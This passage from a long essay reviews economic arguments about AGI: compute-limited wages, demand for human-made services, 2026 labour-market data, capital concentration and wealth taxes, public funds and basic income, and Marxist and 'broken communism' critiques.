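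How quickly such losses happen depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that wages move gradually if AI systems could already do the work but compute is scarce, because firms automate a task only once they can spare the compute for it. If compute is plentiful and only a better algorithm is missing, the wage for a skill can drop suddenly once it is found.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the compute needed for a task keeps falling, which Restrepo's main premise rules out. If it fell equally for every task, wages would stay the same, because replacing a worker would take less compute but each unit of compute would produce more goods. Uneven progress lowers some wages and raises others. The translator, whose work now takes little compute to replicate, loses nine tenths of the wage, and the plumber earns ten times as much. The labour share falls in both cases, even if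 the number of chips stays the same.

Competition for land and energy is a more serious threat, because people need both to work and to live. Suppose a baker who uses no AI sells $200 of bread a day and spends $50 on rent and electricity, leaving $150. If data centres and robot factories bid the rent and electricity up to $190, while automated bakeries keep bread cheap, the baker has $10 left. Moving to a zone without AI doesn't help, since the zone needs land and power too.

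Restrepo accepts that the guarantee fails here. He replies that AGI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and land rents taken together would still rise. But a baker who rents could still be worse off, because that total can rise while wages fall. Waste heat also limits how far the energy supply can grow on one planet.

Labour's share falls to zero only if compute keeps growing or each task keeps needing less of it. Thompson and colleagues doubt that past growth in compute will continue. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Companies can still buy more chips, as they have been doing, but without further efficiency gains, twice the compute costs twice as much.

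High running costs could also delay replacement. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Work that people want from people

All of this assumes that enough compute can replace anybody. Thompson and colleagues doubt this is true of athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. They add that this exception needn't slow growth, since an economy can grow without more football.

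In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, makes a broader version of this argument. He describes a "relational sector" in which customers are paying partly for a person's involvement. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people will have more money to spend on this sector, and Imas expects jobs to shift there too.

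Work and spending have shifted between sectors before. Around 1900, 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas cites a study that attributes over three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Rich households already devote a larger share of their spending to restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher in these categories.

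Imas also has experimental evidence that people care who made a thing. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44% in value when only one copy existed instead of many, while AI-generated prints gained 21%. Buyers seemed to feel that an AI image could always be made again. The result counts against Ishizaki and Sugiyama's copied person, since people pay extra for something with no copies. But we can't tell from a premium on art prints what people would pay for a human nurse if a better machine were available.

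Even a mild taste for human work could in theory keep the labour share high. Trammell illustrates this with a consumer whose satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work. Machines alone can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and people can add at most 1. Suppose L stays at 1 while K grows, and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to the consumer:

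| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

This is the opposite of Restrepo's result because the consumer eventually has enough of everything machines make, so another truckload of gadgets is worth less to them than a concert ticket. In Restrepo's model, people never have enough, because twice the compute always produces almost twice as much of what they value.

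Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero, for several reasons:

- **Other things are scarce too.** There are only so many natural beaches and historical artefacts. Some spending is also a contest, as in warfare or litigation, where each side wants more than the other however much both have.
- **Human work takes up the customer's time.** An evening at a human concert is an evening without whatever machines can offer instead. Most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse even if the ride were free.
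- **New products keep arriving.** An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Superintelligent machines would presumably invent much more.
- **The rich can compete for status by owning things.** Some people would rather have the largest fortune than the largest staff.

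The third reason seems the strongest, because there is evidence for it. Trammell cites a study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. Yet labour's share of income fell as the country got richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital. What rich people buy today may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone would buy in a much richer future, since the products they would choose over human services don't exist yet.

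Trammell and Imas disagree less than this suggests. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Much of the difference comes from which jobs they have in mind. Trammell points out that the wage bill in arts, entertainment and recreation is less than 0.6% of US GDP, while Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in the relational sector. But many of those jobs are done by people because no machine can yet do them. Hospitals need nurses to change dressings and notice when a patient gets worse, as well as to be kind. Nobody can tell how many patients would pay extra for a human nurse until machines can do the practical tasks.

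Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both economists in June 2026, raised another difficulty. People would buy things from machines as well as from each other, but machines wouldn't buy coffee from human baristas. Money would keep flowing out of the human economy, which would shrink as a share of the whole. But that money would go to the machines' owners, who may be human and may like being served by a barista. It would fail to come back only if they invested it in more machines, as Trammell expects of the people who end up with most of the wealth. Demand for human services also depends on customers having money, and people who have lost their wages can't pay for a human therapist without another source of income.

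Customers must also be able to tell what a person made. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) warns that handmade ceramics and tailoring are especially easy to imitate, so potters and tailors will need a reliable way to prove the origin of their work. Jobs in which the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility are better protected, but only while that law remains in force.

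### Jobs and pay in 2026

American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). It fell partly because people left the workforce. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but monthly figures are volatile, and employers have added an average of about 70,000 jobs a month so far in 2026. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, the smallest increase in almost six years. The AI boom has created jobs in data centre construction.

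The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.1%. In Restrepo's model, labour's share can fall while pay rises, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause of this fall. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the share had already fallen from 66.2% in 1960 to between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010. McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, attributes the long decline to weaker bargaining power, technology and globalisation. Imas told Patel about a paper that finds no decline when the accounting rules are held constant.

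If AI is already replacing people, the effect should appear first among young workers in the jobs AI does best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers kept their jobs. Their August 2026 update found that from November 2022 to June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones, according to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień* (2026). Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than laying people off. The study doesn't establish how much of the gap AI caused.

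Other evidence is mixed. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, although total employment in those occupations grew. The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people across the bloc. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports both European results. The ifo and Eurofound studies used different age groups and measures of exposure, so both may be right.

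Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI aren't necessarily replaced by it. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compared American employment in 2017–19 with 2023–26. On its scale of exposure from 0 to 3.5, construction labourers are near the bottom, and accountants and software developers are near the top. For each extra point, men's employment grew by 6.3%, while women's barely changed.

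These figures all come from an economy in which AI still can't do most jobs from start to finish, and wages in such an economy are a poor guide to wages after AGI. In the example of the translator and the plumber, labour receives half of all income when AI can do one of the two jobs, but 0.02% once AI can do both.

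## Who would own the wealth, and could it be shared?

If everyone owned the same amount of compute, a falling labour share would do little harm, because people would collect in dividends what they lost in wages. Ownership today is far from equal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argued in December 2025 that full automation would make it increasingly unequal unless governments stepped in. By full automation they mean that every product has a close machine-made substitute and machines are plentiful. People might still work in such an economy, and might even earn a lot.

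### How capital accumulation used to correct itself

The argument starts from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, their fortunes grow faster than everyone else's until a war or a spendthrift heir depletes them. Most economists rejected this as an account of the past, and Trammell and Patel agree with them.

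They compare capital to wells in a desert. Suppose a few families own all the wells and sell 100 barrels of water a day at $10 each, for $1,000. The families dig more wells until they are selling 200 barrels a day. Water is now so plentiful that the price drops to $4, and the families together take in only $800. Most of the benefit of their digging has gone to the people who buy the water.

Machines have worked much like the wells. Each one needed an operator, as a delivery van needs a driver, so every extra machine earned less and employers competed harder for workers. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited by Trammell and Patel, found strong evidence that capital and labour are complements in the American economy.

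A robot that needs no operator stays useful no matter how many other robots there are. Under full automation, accumulating capital would therefore no longer raise wages or lower the return on capital by much, so a large fortune could keep compounding.

### Who owns capital now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average amount. If the average income is $100,000 and the Gini coefficient is 0.42, two random people's incomes differ by $84,000 on average.

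It may be easier to picture a society in which some people share everything equally and the rest have nothing. Its Gini coefficient is the fraction who have nothing. The figures that Trammell and Patel give translate like this:

| | Gini coefficient | As unequal as if everything belonged equally to |
|---|---|---|
| US income, before redistribution | 0.42 | 58% of people |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 | 37% |
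| US wealth | 0.75 | 25% |
| US holdings of publicly traded shares | Above 0.9 | Under 10% |

If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same types of assets in the same proportions, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. But richer and poorer people hold different assets. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain far more. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%.

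The fastest-growing companies may not be on the stock market. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology. Large investors can pay experts to assess these assets, while small investors have to guess their value. AI might narrow this gap by making companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, but at a reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so its early backers have had most of the growth so far.

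### Two families

Suppose two families each have $1 million that earns 10% a year, and no other income. One saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 9% a year. The other saves half, so its wealth grows by 5%.

| | Saves 90% | Saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | $1 million | $1 million |
| Spending in the first year | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Wealth after a century | $5.5 billion | $132 million |
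| Yearly spending after a century | $55 million | $6.6 million |

The thrifty family ends up with about 42 times as much. It spends less than the other for the first 43 years, which is one reason such dynasties are rare. Differences in returns have a similar effect. If both families saved 90% but one earned 12% because it could invest in private companies, that family would own about five times as much as the other after a century.

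In the past, wages and new companies limited this process. Someone whose parents had spent everything could earn a living and start saving again, and founders regularly became richer than families with inherited wealth. If machines start the companies as well as do the work, the profits go to whoever owns the machines, and a family that has spent its fortune has no way to rebuild it. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to guard against this with trusts that pay their descendants an income but never let them spend the capital.

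Some checks would survive, such as large families dividing their wealth among more heirs. If each generation of the thrifty family had three children and each generation of the other had two, four rounds of inheritance would cut the gap in wealth per heir from 42-fold to about eightfold.

### Would capital keep growing, and would people still own it?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. It could rise to 70% and stop, for example. Capital can grow without limit only if one more machine always earns enough to make saving for it worthwhile. Albrecht supposes that savers want a return of about 3% a year and that the newest AI hardware loses about 30% of its value each year as better models appear. Each additional machine must then earn about 33% of its price every year, no matter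 how many machines already exist.

This hurdle is lower than it looks because the progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes new ones cheaper. If a chip costs $100 this year and an identical one costs $70 next year, the first must earn $33 in a year but the second only about $23. Shortages of land or energy could still stop capital accumulation. But even if capital's share of income stopped rising at 70% or 80%, incomes would be far more unequal than they are now.

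In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi thinks the original essay's conclusion follows from its premises, but he disputes those premises. The essay assumes, without saying so, that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they will be able to manage it sensibly when machines far outthink them, and that property law will protect fortunes of any size indefinitely.

Allowing AI systems to own property would break the first of these. If an AI started with the same million as the two families and earned the same 10% a year but spent nothing, after a century it would own 105 times as much as the less thrifty family. Denying AI systems property rights would avoid this, but Zvi thinks it would make it hard for them to do business.

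Zvi also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. Thompson adds that if AI did bring abundance, ideas about property would probably change a good deal along the way. His objection weakens confident forecasts of equality as much as those of inequality, since nobody can say which way the law would change. The family example describes what would happen under present rules, which are the part of it least likely to last a century.

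People also disagree about whether the gap matters. Zvi would happily accept a thousand times today's wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies. Patel thinks gaps on that scale are hard to justify however well everybody lives. Preventing poverty would cost much less than stopping the gap from growing. If the economy became 100 times as large, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. To keep the thrifty family's wealth growing no faster than the other family's, the government would have to collect about 4.4% of that wealth every year, or 44% of the thrifty family's income. Zvi accepts one reason to care about the gap, which is that the very rich can turn money into political power.

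### Taxing an economy without wages

Governments would face these choices just as their main source of revenue was shrinking. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on labour bring in about half of tax revenue and taxes on consumption another 30%, according to Mint's *How to share the AI windfall*. A 40% tax on wages raises 26% of national income if labour receives 65% of that income, but only 0.4% if labour receives 1%.

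Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove a general version of this. As capital's share of income approaches one, the most that any tax on labour can raise as a share of output approaches zero. Players in 26 crisis-simulation games run by the research organisation RAND, and reported in its *Infinite Potential*, also worried that income tax receipts would fall as more people needed help. The games can't show how an economy would behave, only what experienced officials fear.

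**Consumption.** Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to taxes on spending, such as value-added tax. The main advantage of these taxes is that they don't discourage saving. If a 25% tax raises the price of $100 of groceries to $125, someone with $125 can buy the groceries now, or invest the money at 10% and buy $110 worth (before tax) next year. Waiting brings 10% more groceries, just as it would without the tax. A 50% tax on investment income would cut the reward for waiting to 5%.

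A country can adopt a consumption tax on its own, and most rich countries already have the systems to collect one, though the United States has no national version. But people who spend little pay little tax. After a century, the thrifty family owns 42 times as much as the other but spends only about eight times as much, so it pays about eight times the tax. A government could tax big spenders at a higher rate, but Trammell and Patel warn that if the rich expect a later government to lower that rate, they can delay their spending until then.

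Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, and call it "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They later accepted that taxing consumption could equalise what people have after tax, but only a tax on capital would also keep ownership from concentrating.

Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying. Savers who insist on a certain return will save less if a tax cuts into it, and with fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. In a simple case that ignores wear and tear, savers insist on 4% a year after tax, and capital's share of income is one third. A 20% tax on capital income means that capital must earn 5% before tax, so people build fewer machines until the return rises that far. In the standard model, the stock of machines shrinks by 28% and wages fall by 11%. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they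 would be nearly 2% worse off than before the tax.

This is a serious objection to taxing capital heavily while most people still live on wages, but a weaker one once machines can do everything. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, wages don't depend on how much compute there is, so a smaller stock of machines doesn't lower them. But growth in such an economy comes from reinvesting, so a tax that discourages saving slows growth for as long as it lasts, as Trammell and Patel admit.

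A capital tax also needs agreement between countries, because investors can go elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100% return, which is conceivable when robots build robots, this would take no more than a year.

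Governments have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Havens have been easy to threaten because they have few workers and therefore small economies. An automated haven would not need workers, so it could attract the world's robot factories and outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Albrecht points out that even a worldwide tax couldn't stop people from avoiding it by saving less.

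Taxing large inheritances might reduce saving less than other capital taxes would. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. Zvi objects that after superintelligence the very rich might not die, in which case there would be nothing to inherit.

**Land, minerals and exceptional profits.** A national government could tax land and minerals without other countries' agreement, because owners can't move them abroad and taxing them doesn't reduce how much exists. But the tax would raise little. It can't take more than the rent, since nobody would want to own land that was taxed for more than it earned, and natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, not counting urban land. That share might rise towards 100% once robot factories and solar panels had filled the planet,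 but Trammell and Patel expect it to stay low for a long time.

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents, meaning returns above what an investor needed to go ahead. If a company would have built a data centre for a 10% return and makes 50%, a tax on the other 40 percentage points doesn't change its decision. But it is hard to tell whether a high return is a rent or a lucky result that investors needed to offset their losses elsewhere. Suppose ten start-ups each raise $1 million, nine fail, and the tenth pays back $12 million. As a group, the investors have made 20%. If the government took half of the winner's $11 million profit and didn't compensate the losers, the investors would recover only $6.5 million of their $10 million.

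**Tokens, chips and robots.** In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the use of AI models that the seller would collect at the point of sale. Korinek and Lockwood support this only when the buyer is the final consumer, because it then works as a consumption tax. If a bakery had to pay it on the AI that plans its deliveries, the bakery might go back to a worse method to avoid the tax. Korinek and Lockwood object to taxes on chips and robots for a similar reason, at least while people are still the main consumers.

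**Taxing AI-owned capital.** That condition might not last. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy where autonomous AI systems own much of the capital and use it for their own purposes. Taxes on human spending would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing the AI systems to harvesting a forest, which will produce more timber later if people cut less now.

Suppose the machines' capital is worth $100 trillion and would grow by 20% a year if left alone:

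| Share of capital taken each year | People receive at first | People receive 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4 trillion a year | $78 trillion a year |
| 10% | $10 trillion a year | $67 trillion a year |

The best tax rate depends on how impatient people are. In a simple version of the model, it equals the rate at which they discount the future, which economists often put at about 4% a year, and the machines' growth rate makes no difference. But the proposal works only if a government can collect $4 trillion a year from systems that control most of the economy, which the model assumes.

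### Cash, shares or compute

After raising money, a government must decide what to give people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to ordinary people:

| Proposal | What people get | Who must keep cooperating | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | The owners of the machines | The owners fall out or lose interest |
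| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Legislators and taxpayers | A later government cuts it, or the taxed companies leave |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | Whoever runs the fund | Officials manage it badly or for their own ends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts that enforce shareholders' rights | People sell too early or invest badly |
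| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can shut down particular machines | Nobody, once the devices work | Somebody shuts down something vital |

The order matters if people fear the payments might stop. Basic income depends on continued willingness to support people whose work is worth little. Trammell and Ho note that every developed country already supports many such people, above all the elderly, though today's elderly have votes and working relatives. Shares give somewhat better protection, because they keep paying dividends even if the company moves abroad.

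Trammell and Ho consider why the state should buy shares for people who could buy their own with a basic income. Some people would save too little, having grown up in a world where they could always get a job. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who own no shares, from a few overly powerful owners. And a large fund can invest in private companies that don't accept small savers.

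Korinek and Lockwood recommend that a public fund buy its shares before the transition, as a kind of insurance. If AI proves disappointing, the fund still owns ordinary investments. If most income goes to AI, the public already has a stake, and the government doesn't need to introduce a huge tax in the middle of a crisis.

Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. Android Authority's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* reports that the resulting fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5% would give each American about $1,000. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list to run the fund, and the commission could block company decisions that harmed the public.

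Sanders cites the precedent of Alaska, where a state fund pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry* rates the bill's chances in Congress as slim. Even a one-time tax would harm investment unless investors believed it wouldn't be repeated.

At 2026 prices, a fund that owned half of America's leading AI companies would pay each person less in a year than a typical full-time worker earns in a week. To pay everyone $20,000 a year, it would have to be worth $140 trillion. The gap shows that investors are not yet pricing in a world where these companies earn most of the income. The fund would grow if AI did take over most of the economy, so the small dividend is not an argument against owning shares.

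Voluntary schemes are smaller still. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and up to 2% more each time its value rises by half. At the reported valuation, the first 5% would amount to a one-time $220 to $290 per American. Diamandis (2026), in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*, finds that the fund and Elon Musk's promised gift of SpaceX shares to American children together equal about two days of the nation's pay.

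In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and higher capital gains taxes for those at the top, but didn't specify who would pay for the fund. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, Nicastro (2026) makes the free-market argument that such taxes discourage investment in start-ups. Nicastro also doubts that governments should manage more money, given that American state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt. That objection applies to a state-run fund but much less to shares that people hold themselves.

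*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates that AI would have to be five or six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP without new taxes or new jobs. In the United States, that would be roughly $10,000 a person each year. The state would still have to collect its share of the profits, and it could collect too little to fund the payments if companies moved abroad.

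Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving people compute instead of cash, to use or to sell. The idea makes some sense in Restrepo's model, where granting someone the compute needed to replace a worker would bring in exactly one wage. But the grant has to be a share of all compute, not a fixed amount. If there are 100 people and 10,000 such units of compute, giving each person one unit distributes only 1% of the total, while dividing a fifth of the total equally would give each person twenty wages. Handing out chips would not work for long either, because a chip that loses 30% of its value each year keeps less than 3% of it after ten years.

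Nobody knows which of these worlds to prepare for, and some policies suit only one. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who examined how different AI scenarios would affect American government debt, put particular value on policies that work across many scenarios. Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute. They consider whether each policy works across many scenarios, whether it protects people's welfare, whether it gives them a say, and whether a government could carry it out. Separating welfare from having a say is useful because a generous basic income could protect people's welfare without giving them a say.

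A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures and chooses a negative income tax as the central policy. The government might, for example, guarantee everyone $15,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for every dollar they earn. Someone earning $10,000 would receive another $10,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $30,000. If wages vanished, everyone would get the full $15,000, so the scheme would become a basic income without a new law. It would cost little in a mild disruption and a great deal in a severe one, and one of the taxes above would still have to fund it. An automated system of AI agents produced the paper's ranking of measures, which is more organised judgement than evidence.

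### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Poor countries have had plenty of workers with too little equipment, so a new sewing machine could add more to output there than in a rich country. Companies moved factories there, and wages rose.

Full automation would remove that advantage, because the sewing machine would no longer need anyone to run it. Suppose a rich country has $200,000 of capital per person and a poor one has $10,000. If both earn 10% and reinvest the same share of it, the rich country permanently stays 20 times as rich as the poor one. People in the poor country may still become much better off, but they would lose their means of catching up.

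Some countries could live on their natural resources. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would remain poor by comparison even if they owned every mine and oil field on Earth. They don't even own all the resources within their borders. Foreigners hold about half of South Africa's, for example.

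Most proposals for sharing the wealth would share it only within one country. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and if it paid everyone in the world instead, the $1,000 payment would shrink to about $44. A country without AI companies could tax the AI tokens its residents buy, but those residents would bear much of the cost through higher prices.

A poor country could instead buy shares in foreign AI and robotics companies while its workers still had wages to save from. It would still receive dividends if the companies moved. But its low income would limit how many shares it could buy, and it would depend on foreign courts to enforce its ownership rights. Failing that, rich countries could tax their capital and send some of the money abroad. Trammell and Patel think such transfers would be even more valuable than they are today, but even more utopian than a global capital tax.

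## Would capitalism survive, and what might replace it?

A basic income or a public fund would change who receives the machines' earnings, but much of the surrounding economy could carry on as before. Investors would still own companies, and shops would still charge for bread. The three parts of capitalism (wage labour, private ownership of capital and market prices) don't always go together:

| | Wage labour | Private ownership of capital | Market prices |
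|---|---|---|---|
| United States today | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Cotton plantations before 1865 | Very little | Yes, including ownership of people | Yes |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Almost none | Planners set most prices |
| Yugoslavia around 1970 | Workers shared their firm's income | Little in industry | For many goods |
| Restrepo's model, long after AGI | A tiny share of income | Yes | Yes |

Superintelligence threatens wage labour more directly than it threatens private ownership or markets, which would not necessarily disappear if wage labour did. Writers who predict the end of capitalism often mean different parts of it.

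### Marx on machines

In *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his 1857–58 notebooks, Karl Marx describes a factory that runs as one automatic system, in which workers only watch the machines and guard against interruptions. He explains why owners want such a factory in terms of how the working day is divided.

Suppose a worker produces the equivalent of a day's wages in six hours but works for twelve. The owner gets the output of the other six. A machine that doubles output per hour cuts the time needed to cover the wages to three hours. The working day could now shrink to nine hours and still leave the owner six, but the owner does better by keeping it at twelve and getting the output of nine. For Marx, this is why machines that could have given workers free time make them spend more of the day working for the owner.

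As industry develops, output comes to depend less on hours worked and more on science and technology. In Marx's theory, profit still comes only from hours worked, so owners keep reducing the source of their own profits. He calls capital "the moving contradiction" for this reason, and expects production for exchange to break down. But he thinks communism will follow only if workers take over the surplus themselves.

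Marx also distinguished between a machine and its ownership. A loom would still weave if it stopped being anyone's capital, just as gold would still be useful if nobody used it as money. He thought that if everyone owned the machines together, people would measure wealth by their free time.

Scholars disagree about how much weight to give these notes. *Marx against Marx* treats the fragment as an anomaly in Marx's thought, and Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, calls it a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*.

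The economist Branko Milanovic applies Marx's theory of profit to AI. In that theory, the rate of profit is the surplus that workers produce, divided by everything the owner has spent on machines, materials and wages. Milanovic, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, argues that an automated industry can stay profitable only alongside another that employs many people. Suppose workers in both industries produce a surplus equal to their wages:

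| | Machines and materials | Wages | Surplus produced | Profit after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated industry | 900 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Labour-intensive industry | 100 | 900 | 900 | 500 |

Investors move their money to wherever it earns the most, which evens out the rate of profit at 50%. The automated industry therefore makes a profit of 500, although its own workers produce a surplus of only 100. If the labour-intensive industry disappeared and the automated one dismissed its last workers, the surplus would be zero, and so would profit. Milanovic concludes that capitalism can't survive full automation without massive redistribution.

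The argument relies on Marx's theory that only labour creates surplus value, which most economists reject. In Restrepo's model, chips earn an income because they are useful and scarce, whether or not anybody works. Milanovic also offers a version that doesn't rely on Marx's theory: without wages, nobody could afford what the machines make. But if robots produce $100 of goods, somebody receives the $100. The owners could spend it on yachts or on more robots. Demand would fall short only if they did neither, so the loss of wages wouldn't by itself abolish profit.

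Marx gave his fullest sketch of what should follow capitalism in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), his comments on the draft programme of a German workers' party. He distinguishes two phases of communism, both with common ownership of the means of production. In the first, people receive certificates for the hours they work, after society deducts a share for worn-out equipment, new investment, emergencies, administration, schools, health care and people who can't work. If that share is a quarter, someone who works 40 hours can collect goods that took 30 hours to make. In the higher phase, once production is abundant and people work because they want to, each contributes according to ability and receives according to need.

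Full automation would make the first phase impossible. Nobody would have any hours of work to certify, and everyone would depend on the fund for people who can't work. An economy with common ownership would have to go straight to distribution by need, or to some other rule such as equal shares.

Marx thought it a mistake to concentrate on distribution, because who gets what depends on who owns the means of production. He wrote that people who own nothing except their ability to work can work only with the owners' permission, and so live only with their permission. By this reasoning, a basic income paid out of privately owned machines would be insecure however generous it was. Superintelligence would make matters worse for people without property, because their ability to work would no longer be worth much to owners.

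### Broken communism

Marx expected classes to disappear. Ishizaki and Sugiyama expect two classes with a gulf between them, and they reach this in five steps:

1. Machines replace human labour.
2. Society divides into those who hold superintelligence and those who don't.
3. The holders impose a ceiling on everyone else's technology, so that no rival can catch up.
4. Below the ceiling, people compete with each other under rules that the holders have written.
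5. The whole world comes under a single system of rules.

Step 1 requires machines that are cheap as well as capable, and even then it removes only wage labour. A retired couple living on dividends does no paid work but still lives under capitalism.

The conclusion depends mostly on step 2, which has little support. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's formula has no term for owners, so exclusive possession is an added assumption. Possession also comes in degrees. One person might rent a superintelligence by the minute, another might own shares in the company that runs it, and a third might have the only password. The renter could get tax advice as good as a billionaire's but would lose it if the company closed the account. Only the person with the password could set rules for the other two.

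Ishizaki and Sugiyama argue that the holders of superintelligence would impose the ceiling in step 3 because they would find it unacceptable for anyone else to gain comparable power. A lone ruler might well think so, but a company makes money by selling access. If five companies had superintelligence and agreed to keep it from the public, any one of them could break the agreement and win all the customers. The ceiling therefore requires a single holder, or several who can enforce an agreement among themselves.

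Companies would be less tempted to sell to the public if people had no wages or capital, because they would lose little revenue by refusing. Distributing wealth early, for instance through widely held shares, would make a ceiling more expensive to maintain.

Step 4 rests on Ishizaki and Sugiyama's view that people have a biological drive to compete, so rulers who leave human bodies unaltered must give people something to compete over. Like athletics, the contests would absorb those involved but have no practical use and pose no threat to the owners. People might also live in simulated worlds that they couldn't tell from reality.

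Ishizaki and Sugiyama call this competition illusory, which is only partly right. If two bakers under such a regime compete for customers, the better one still sells more bread. But neither has any say over the rules, including whether to have a market at all. No one person can abolish capitalism today either, but voters can elect a party that promises to change it. The loss in step 4 is therefore political, and people could suffer it with or without a market.

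In step 5, Ishizaki and Sugiyama say it is certain that the holders of superintelligence will shape the world, but they describe a race between the United States, China and perhaps Israel. That race would produce a single set of rules only if one country won or the winners agreed. If two countries reached superintelligence at about the same time, each might impose its own system on half the world.

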